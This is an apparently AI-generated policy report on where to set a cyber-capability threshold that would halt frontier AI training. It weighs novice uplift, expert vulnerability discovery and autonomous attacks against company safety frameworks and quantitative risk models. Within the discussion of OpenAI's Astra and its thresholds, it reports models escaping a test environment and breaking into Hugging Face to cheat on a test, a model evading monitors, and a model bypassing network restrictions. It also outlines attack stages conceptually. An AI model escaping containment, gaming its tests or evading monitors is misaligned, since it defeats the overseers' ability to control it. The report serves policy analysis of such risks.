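# Which level of AI hacking ability should trigger a halt in frontier AI training: helping novices, expert-level vulnerability discovery, or autonomous attack

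## What a cyber halt threshold is, and the three levels proposed

A cyber halt threshold is a level of hacking ability at which the parties to an agreement commit in advance to stop training more capable AI models. The agreement would cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Companies train these models on many thousands of specialised chips, which process huge quantities of text and code and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A model that learns to write and repair software also learns a good deal about how to attack it. Anyone negotiating a limit between states would therefore need to decide early on what level of hacking ability should halt frontier training.

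Frontier training could be halted once models can help unskilled people attack, once they match elite researchers at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, or once they can run whole intrusions against well-defended targets with no human directing them. If the trigger is set too late, the dangerous model will already exist, but if it is set too early, states will give up the benefits of better models, including some for defenders. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) says a model with top-tier cyber skills might help defence at least as much as attack, though he would not count on it in the short run.

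### Halts, safeguards and restricted releases

Most existing triggers require something milder than a halt in training. Karnofsky describes the general form as an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay release or further development. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly defines a capability threshold as a predefined capability at which additional safety measures become necessary. A company that crosses such a line might train the model to refuse harmful requests, guard its weights against thieves, or restrict the release to customers it has vetted. The model stays in use and work on its successor continues, unless the protections are late. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 to tighten security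 and monitoring, continued on a smaller scale, and restarted its large training run on 28 August. This was a safeguard trigger working as intended, and it did not require anyone outside the company to stop.

A halt threshold binds all the parties to an agreement, and one company cannot lift the halt by improving its own safeguards. The closest proposal in the treaty literature, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), would have an international network of government AI safety institutes audit large models and pause development when the institutes judge the risk unacceptable. A cyber halt threshold would replace that open-ended judgement with a stated ability. Because a halt is far more drastic than a safeguard, a good trigger for a safeguard can be a bad trigger for a halt. A company that learns its model is helping beginners break into websites can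 add filters within weeks, whereas a halt would stop all frontier training on the same finding.

The event that triggers a halt is distinct from the limit that developers must then obey. Most drafts express the limit in computing power, counted in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but notes that a limit based on what the trained system can do would be preferable. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want computing power to be the trigger too, arguing that tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would use broad capability tests only to adjust the computing limit as training becomes more efficient. Their objection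 is stronger against a trigger meant to cover every risk from AI than against a cyber trigger, which targets a particular danger. A halt could begin when AI reaches a set level of hacking ability, and then limit the computing power that developers may use for training.

The halt would apply to training rather than to the use of existing models mainly because training needs far more hardware, which makes it easier to control. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the hardware for training a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Three Berkeley professors, writing in Mint in 2026, estimate that going significantly beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a cheat would have to disguise what all of them were doing. By contrast, Barnett notes that the weights of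 the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which anyone can copy, so a state that had deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival. Barnett and the professors all argue that governments can restrain AI development, but concede that training will become harder to control as it becomes more efficient. For now, training still takes vastly more hardware than running a model.

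Another reason is that a model may be dangerous before its release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow with the models' capability. If a model that can hack pursues something its developers did not intend, it may do damage from the training cluster without a malicious user, and restricting its release would not prevent this.

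A halt stops the training of successor models but leaves in place the model that triggered it. The trigger should therefore be the highest level of hacking ability that states are willing to tolerate.

### One intrusion, from first access to final objective

Suppose a group wants to shut down a regional water company's pumps. It first maps the systems the company exposes to the internet, such as its website, mail server and remote login page for staff. It then needs a way in, such as a stolen password or a **vulnerability**, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An **exploit** is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The exploit fails if the company has installed the software maker's fix for that vulnerability. A **zero-day** is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so the company has no fix to install.

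The first computer the group breaks into rarely controls the pumps. It may be the laptop of someone in the billing department, where the group has only an ordinary user's rights. The group then looks for another flaw that will give it administrator control of the laptop, a step called privilege escalation. It collects any passwords it finds there and uses them to reach other machines, which is called lateral movement. Throughout, it tries to avoid detection by security software and staff. Finally, it reaches the computer that controls the pumps and switches them off. In another intrusion, the final objective might be to copy secret documents, or to encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom.

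Well-built software has several layers of defence. A web browser, for example, runs each page's code in a closed compartment called a sandbox. To take over a computer through a malicious page, an attacker needs one exploit to run code inside the sandbox, another to escape it, and possibly a third to control the operating system. An **exploit chain** is a series of exploits used together to get past successive defences. A **hardened target** is a system whose operators install security updates promptly, monitor it, and follow current good practice. Old exploits do not work on it and a stolen password alone may not be enough, so an attacker usually needs zero-days, great patience, or both.

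The stages of an attack are the same when AI models carry it out without a human. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that the models first exploited an unknown vulnerability, then escalated their privileges, moved across systems, and took information that helped them cheat on their test.

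### The three levels

AI can help different attackers at different points on this path. CSIS compares each harmful outcome to a gate of a certain height, and an attacker's skills, money and access to a ladder that reaches part of the way up, to which AI adds rungs. The same model may get an intelligence service over a gate and leave a beginner far below the top, so a threshold has to specify which attackers it covers.

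**Novice uplift** is how much more unskilled attackers can achieve with an AI system than without it. For example, a teenager who has never written a program might give up on the first evening without a model, but break into a small firm's neglected server and encrypt its files when a model explains each error message. Novice uplift excludes what unskilled attackers could already do with ready-made attack tools and tutorials. This level is mostly about how many people can attack.

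**Expert-level discovery** means finding previously unknown, serious flaws in well-tested software as well as elite human researchers do. A halt at this level would also require the model to be able to turn those flaws into working exploits. For example, a model might read the source code of a widely used browser, find a flaw that years of professional review have missed, and write code that exploits it. People may still pick the target and run the operation. Karnofsky's version of this trigger is a dramatic acceleration in the discovery of high-value vulnerabilities and exploits. He writes that finding flaws does not by itself cause a disaster, but that enough good exploit chains at once might overwhelm the people who write and install patches.

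An **autonomous end-to-end attack** is an intrusion that AI carries out from first access to final objective, given only a goal. As a halt threshold, the term refers to attacks on hardened targets, because an attack on an unpatched machine with published exploits proves much less. For example, an operator gives the system a single instruction to obtain a named aircraft maker's design files. The system finds a way in, does everything the group did at the water company, and delivers the files.

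Models may not reach the three levels in order, and a higher level may not include the ones below it. A model could be excellent at finding vulnerabilities but bad at moving through a network undetected. Karnofsky allows for this when he treats vulnerability discovery as a narrow skill that a model might have without broader operational ability. Another model could carry out a complete intrusion into a poorly maintained network without using a zero-day.

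Karnofsky lists a novice trigger for chemical and biological weapons but not for cyber attacks. His other cyber trigger is the ability to raise a moderately resourced state programme to the level of the top intelligence services, which is uplift for professionals. He calls his list a sketch based on rough damage estimates and conversations with specialists, so the omission is only weak evidence against using novice uplift as the halt threshold.

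### Five tests of a good trigger

A trigger should be tied to catastrophic harm. Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, after allowing for the countermeasures people would take once they saw the danger. He gives fraud as an example of a threat that countermeasures would reduce, since banks would spend more on detection after the first incidents. He set that bar for costly safeguards, and the bar for a halt should be higher.

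It should also *trigger early enough* to give states time to agree that the line has been crossed and to stop the training runs. Developers keep working during that time, and they can also make a model more capable after its training ends. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes a "yellow line", an early-warning level set below the red line that marks unacceptable danger. But one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that a red line set too early could handicap beneficial development.

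The parties must also be able to *measure the capability reliably*. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes to a test's wording can shift a model's results considerably. Results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a trained model can do through prompts, tools, computing budget or light further training. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This is a problem for a halt threshold, because a pass would trigger the halt and is the less conclusive result. Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could run in practice. For cyber operations, he would have people like those who staff a mid-level state programme use the model to attempt very difficult attacks on consenting organisations. *Open Problems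 in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that thresholds in use remain largely qualitative, which leaves room to argue about whether a model has crossed one.

*Rivals must be able to check it*, because a laboratory may measure its own model perfectly well and still have no way to convince a foreign government. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies the conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. More accurate conditions are generally harder to verify, and the same problem applies to conditions for imposing a limit. He expects companies with money at stake to work towards the letter of a condition whatever its intent, and a halt threshold would give them a reason to make a model look weak. One of the interviewed researchers said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it. Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability,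 but he assumes that states fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would probably insist on a condition they can check.

Finally, the trigger should be a threshold that models have not already crossed. If they have, either the agreement requires an immediate halt, which the parties should debate openly, or everyone will ignore the clause from the day they sign. It also matters which models have crossed it. If only one company's guarded system has the ability, a halt can still keep it from spreading through later models. But a halt won't remove the ability from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

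By late 2026 this last test had some practical relevance. OpenAI had placed one model, GPT-6 Astra, at the highest cyber level in its own rules because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. No two states had agreed on a level of hacking ability at which training should stop. The understanding that the US Treasury secretary reported from the November summit with China was about human involvement in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

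## How AI companies' own rules define dangerous cyber capability

Several AI companies have published rules for themselves, often called frontier safety frameworks, that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company will then take. States have not agreed on a cyber threshold, so these rules are the best record of the thresholds anyone has set. The companies know their models well, but they also have products to sell, so the rules are better evidence of what a company was willing to promise than of where the danger begins.

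### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is at least as high as the one Karnofsky set for costly safeguards, so OpenAI was considering harm on roughly the scale that would justify a halt.

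Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the High level when it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from expanding their operations. OpenAI gives two ways this could happen but introduces them with "including", so there may be others. The Critical level has only two conditions, and meeting either is enough.

The table sorts these clauses by the level they come closest to. It also covers OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document published in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. Its Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording.

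| Clause | OpenAI's wording | Closest level | What OpenAI must do on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | "material technical assistance" to operations that use known attack methods | Novice | Nothing specific to this tier |
| High, operations | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Autonomous, against easier targets | Put safeguards in place before release and tighten security during development |
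| High, vulnerabilities | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Expert, with a lower bar | The same |
| Tier 2 | Either High ability, where it gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" | Expert or autonomous, in the hands of modest groups | Withhold release if the remaining risk is too high |
| Critical, exploits | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a wide range of well-protected critical systems, with no human help | Expert | Halt development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards |
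| Critical, attacks | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a goal | Autonomous | The same |

The two Critical clauses are joined by "or", so a model that can write zero-day exploits for many critical systems is Critical even if it would be caught within minutes of entering a network. In the water company example, the group could use such a model to get in and have people carry out the rest of the intrusion. States that copied OpenAI's wording would halt training at whichever ability came first. If they changed "or" to "and", they would wait until a model had both.

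The exploit clause is also narrow because it requires the model to work without human intervention. If a team of professional researchers used a model to find ten times as many serious flaws as before but had to steer it throughout, the model would not reach Critical, although the team's output might be just as dangerous as a Critical model's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, makes a similar complaint about High, calling it vague, and raises the concern that AI could greatly increase what human hackers can do before it automates anything. Karnofsky's trigger, which is AI that could raise a mid-level state programme to the top rank, would cover that case, but OpenAI's automation clauses might not.

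None of the High or Critical clauses for cyber attacks concerns beginners. By contrast, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but its criteria for tracking a danger suggest a reason. The harm must be severe, and it must have been impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021. A beginner who encrypts a small firm's files meets neither criterion. Even the governance framework, which counts any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, has no threshold defined by what a novice can do. Its description of cyber risk mentions lower barriers to entry for malicious actors, but the closest its tiers come to this is the help for small organisations.

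The industry's method of writing thresholds also directs attention away from novices. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to specify which attackers they have in mind, from novices to advanced state-linked groups, but to begin with the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Its historical examples include NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. Because NotPetya was the work of skilled attackers, working back from an event of that size leads to thresholds based on skilled attackers. The method could miss a catastrophe made up of many small attacks.

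### What the companies promise to do

OpenAI's High level requires the company to protect the model against theft, guard against misuse before outside release, and guard against the model's own unwanted actions before large-scale internal use. Only the Critical level requires OpenAI to "halt further development", and only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had written such standards only for High, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

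OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Although these conditions are serious, the clause shows how one company's promise depends on what its competitors do, which is the problem an agreement between states would be meant to solve.

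Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, version 1.1, made a similar promise. If a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". The threshold depends on how much the model would help someone carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. In April 2026 Meta published the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls a significantly updated and more rigorous version. The corresponding sentence in the new framework commits Meta to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1" and does not mention stopping. In both versions the duty arises only if mitigation fails, so Meta could continue developing a model that has the dangerous ability.

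Anthropic went further in loosening its commitments. It deferred a cyber threshold in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the category in version 3.0. This left the policy without a cyber threshold, though it doesn't mean that Anthropic thought its models harmless. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the company had earlier agreed to pause development when it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February 2026. By August it was working on new benchmarks for the latest cyber capabilities.

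Google DeepMind took a more graduated approach. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional protections. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post it later updated, says the new version adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

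### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High level. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. In its governance framework, OpenAI explains that it has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Such caution would be much more contentious between states, since a government could have to stop its whole frontier programme over a capability that nobody had demonstrated.

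Astra went through the same process one level up, at Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use in which the model acted on its own, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

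The two-week pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. The company was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the company's first of any part of AI development over safety concerns, and noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at Critical.

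It is hard to say how much of this slowdown the threshold caused. In August OpenAI cited both Astra's abilities and its models' attack on Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the attack. It also restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it formally placed Astra at Critical on 1 September. If it had counted the threshold as crossed on 7 August, when it could no longer rule that out, the halt clause would have applied the whole time that smaller training runs continued.

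OpenAI would presumably argue that it strengthened its safeguards first, and that the clause allows development to resume once they are good enough. On 1 September it judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm for release. But its posts from August and September describe particular controls, such as isolated test environments and automatic monitoring, without setting out a general Critical standard to match the one it wrote for High. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still working on its promised revision of the framework, most of which dated from 2023. So OpenAI took burdensome precautions that it might not otherwise have taken, but it did not halt development in the plain sense of the words.

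Astra's release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse harmful hacking requests and limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. This weakened one of the protections OpenAI relied on, although the company found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules in ordinary use.

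A second stop followed within weeks, and no capability threshold triggered it. On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control system that can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order.

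### A company trigger as a model for states

The Astra case shows that a cyber threshold can work as an alarm. OpenAI noticed that a model was close to the line while it was still in development, said so publicly within a day of reaching that conclusion, and found reasons to delay work of great commercial value, though no law required it to stop. A government unsure whether developers can apply such a test could take some encouragement from this.

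It is much less promising as a model for a halt. OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results, decided what protection was adequate, and could rewrite the rule. Under the 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. The staffing of the process is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denied. A rival government would be unlikely to accept a company's word that a halt had begun or ended.

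Outside assessors could help, but their present role is limited. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they will receive deep access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. Their first assessments concern whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, not whether a model has reached a particular level of hacking ability. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

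OpenAI's clause ends the halt once safeguards are good, which would also defeat the purpose of a treaty. The large run that restarted in August was for future versions of Astra. If states adopted the Critical wording and kept this condition, their agreement would require safeguards but only briefly delay training.

Competition makes it harder for any company to prolong a pause. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which added that "neither is stopping". OpenAI later complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is a fair argument for a common rule, though a company that has already paused also benefits if its rivals do the same.

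OpenAI's proposal for a common rule moves away from hacking. As People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold in a series. They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. The scores also miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could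 become much better at attacking computers while its score barely changed.

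## What risk models say about which level leads to catastrophic harm

OpenAI's rules list dangerous abilities and define severe harm, but they do not show how one leads to the other. Risk models are meant to make that connection. They estimate how much more damage attackers would do each year with a given AI model's help than without it. These estimates are not yet good enough for states to compare the three levels directly and halt training at the one that adds the most catastrophic harm, but they show what would have to be true for each level to justify a halt.

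### From an ability to an annual loss

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide cyber attacks into pathways. Each pathway combines a type of attacker with a type of crime, such as amateurs stealing passwords by email or a gang holding a large company's files to ransom. For each one they calculate:

**expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

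Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some crime, each with a 5% chance of success, and each success costs the victim $100,000. About 50 attempts will succeed, costing $5 million in all. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the chance of success to 6%, there will be 72 successes costing $7.2 million. AI has then added $2.2 million, not $7.2 million. The full formula takes this difference for every pathway and adds up the results:

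**added harm = sum over pathways of (N<sub>AI</sub> × P<sub>AI</sub> × h<sub>AI</sub> − N<sub>0</sub> × P<sub>0</sub> × h<sub>0</sub>)**

N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success, and h is the harm per success. The subscript 0 marks the baseline, in which attackers get no useful help from AI.

In a risk model, helping novices mainly raises the number of attempts, because more people can try. Expert-level vulnerability discovery raises the chance of success against well-protected victims, who often have more to lose. Autonomous attack ability also raises the number of attempts, because an operator no longer needs a skilled person for each intrusion.

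### How the chance of success multiplies along an attack

An attack like the one on the water company succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps worked. Anterola and colleagues give illustrative figures for a gang attacking a large company: 60% for getting in, 50% for running its code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for reaching other machines, 90% for collecting data, 85% for getting the data out, and 80% for the final damage or extortion. Each step has at least an even chance of working, but the whole attack has only an 8.4% chance.

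Improving one step of an attack raises the chance of success much less than improving all of them. If AI guaranteed that the gang got in, its overall chance of success would rise from 8.4% to about 14%. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance would be 48%. This is the main reason to worry about autonomous attacks, which require an AI model to be competent at every step. For a zero-day attack on a hardened organisation, the same paper estimates a 20% chance of getting in and a 1.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. Expert-level vulnerability discovery mostly helps with getting in, so it could raise the overall chance up to fivefold, to about 7%.

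The arithmetic differs where attackers can choose between routes, because they fail only if every route fails. If phishing works 40% of the time and exploiting a flaw works 30% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 58% of the time. A model that is very good at finding flaws therefore helps attackers less against a company whose staff already fall for fake emails.

Multiplying the average chances of success at each step can also understate the danger. Suppose half of all teams succeed 90% of the time at each of two steps, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average at each step is 50%, which implies that 25% of attacks succeed, but 41% actually do because the same teams do well at both steps. Multiplying averages would likewise understate the success of an AI model that was strong at every step. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the gang's chance of success from an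 AI model's results on a simulated corporate network, and get 60% rather than 8.4%. They use the higher figure in their estimates of harm and leave the discrepancy unresolved.

### A worked example

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the formula ranks the three levels. None of the attempts would have happened without AI.

| Level | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Successes | Added harm per year |
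|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice uplift | 100,000 | 1% | $50,000 | 1,000 | $50 million |
| Expert-level discovery, used in elite campaigns | 20 | 10% | $500 million | 2 | $1 billion |
| Autonomous attacks | 10,000 | 5% | $2 million | 500 | $1 billion |

Elite and autonomous campaigns cause equal harm, and novices cause a twentieth as much. But modest changes to the assumptions can reorder the table. With 2 million extra attempts, novices would cause as much harm as the other two. That number is not unrealistic, since Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year at password theft alone, without any AI. If autonomous attacks work only against small firms, causing $200,000 of harm per success, their total falls to $100 million. If operators can run 100,000 of them at the original $2 million per success, the total rises to $10 billion.

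The elite total is the most sensitive to the baseline. If an intelligence service would have run 18 of the 20 campaigns anyway, with the same odds, AI is responsible for two attempts and $100 million. But if the service ran the same number of campaigns and AI doubled its chance of success, the table would not include the increase, because it counts only extra attempts.

AI might also increase the harm each successful novice causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists a Microsoft rule under which a model is critical if it meaningfully helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities. If one of the 1,000 successful novices in the table used such help to cause $1 billion in damage, novices would cause slightly more total harm than the other levels. But that danger would come from the model's expert-level ability,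 so a threshold for expert-level discovery would catch it.

### Nine attack scenarios and a panel of experts

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to replace invented numbers with expert judgement. The study, led by the nonprofit SaferAI, covers nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who diverts invoice payments by email, through gangs that encrypt the files of small or large companies, to state teams that cut off electricity and a top intelligence service that steals weapons designs. For each scenario, the researchers multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. They estimated the chance of success from the odds for each tactic the attack needs, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics.

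Their baseline for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms assumes 10 criminal groups of about ten people, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in harm per success, or roughly $102 million a year in total. About a fifth of the harm is ransom. They expect 30% of victims to pay an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack, while recovery costs about $650,000. To check the result, they extended the groups' ransom income to all such criminals and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransom payments for 2024.

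Estimating what AI changes was harder, because no data connect an AI model's test scores to its users' success in real attacks. The researchers chose two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report. They then asked security experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. The study covered only ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five kinds of security expert, and one human expert reviewed its answers.

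With the best AI available in autumn 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur email fraud. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages further. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help professionals.

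Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-skilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. These results do not favour one level overall, but one scenario suggests a jump in danger at about the point where a threshold for expert-level discovery would sit. In that scenario, attackers use an unknown flaw to break into a large electricity company and cut off about a million customers. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 could not give meaningful help with such sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could.

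Human and simulated experts both estimated only one scenario, and the human experts predicted much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large. The eight scenarios with only simulated experts may therefore understate the harm, and the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The results for "current" AI are also out of date. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because the best models solved about 93% of it, though they still considered BountyBench difficult.

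### Dividing up $500 billion

Anterola and colleagues start with other researchers' estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for security spending, and leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported far smaller losses to the FBI in 2024, totaling $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways and five tiers of attacker, then ask what would happen if the public could use an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

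| Attackers and typical crimes | Assumed annual harm without AI | Harm added by public access |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: password theft, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Tier 2: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Tier 3: extortion of large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Tier 4: zero-day attacks, compromise of software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
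| Tier 5: attacks on infrastructure and on whole nations | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

High-volume crime in the bottom two tiers makes up 73% of the added harm. This seems to support halting training once AI can help novices, but the researchers call their parameters illustrative and describe the dominance of these tiers as a modelling choice rather than a finding. They picked the figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion.

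The total also barely depends on advanced hacking ability. It would still be $49.9 billion for an AI model that never completed the simulated network attack, because such a model can already help with fake emails and simple malware. If states had halted training whenever expected harm passed some fixed sum, they would probably have done so before any model could find a zero-day.

The tiny figures for tiers 4 and 5 rest on the questionable assumption that AI draws less skilled people into elite attacks, where most of them fail, but does not help established attackers. The calculation gives the newcomers a 1% chance of success with zero-day attacks, compared with 20% for established attackers. If AI instead doubled the established attackers' chance of success across both tiers, it would add $90 billion a year on the paper's own baseline, more than the total for all five tiers. Karnofsky's trigger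 for uplift to state programmes is aimed at this kind of gain.

The baseline for the top tier is no more reliable. It implies slightly more than one successful attack on a whole nation each year, costing $10 billion, which is far more often than such attacks appear in the public record. The top tier's share of the added harm could therefore be negligible or most of the total, and the paper's figures aren't enough to tell which.

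### Access and the legal definition of catastrophe

Anterola and colleagues also estimate how the harm depends on who can use the AI model. They put the harm at $67.9 billion if the public can use it through the developer's own service, and assume that open weights would double this to $135.8 billion. Filters on the public service would reduce the harm to $39.3 billion, restricting access to vetted customers would reduce it to about $0.3 billion, and keeping the model inside the company would leave almost none. No measurements support these multipliers, but the reasoning for vetted access is plausible. Amateurs rarely pass identity checks, so the researchers leave them with 0.1% of their original exposure, while the top tier keeps 9% because a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

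On these assumptions, safeguards and restricted release prevent most of the harm from novices without a halt in training, but they work less well against skilled attackers. The estimate for a model kept inside the company is probably too low. It covers harm from insiders, intruders and theft, but not from models that attack others during testing, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

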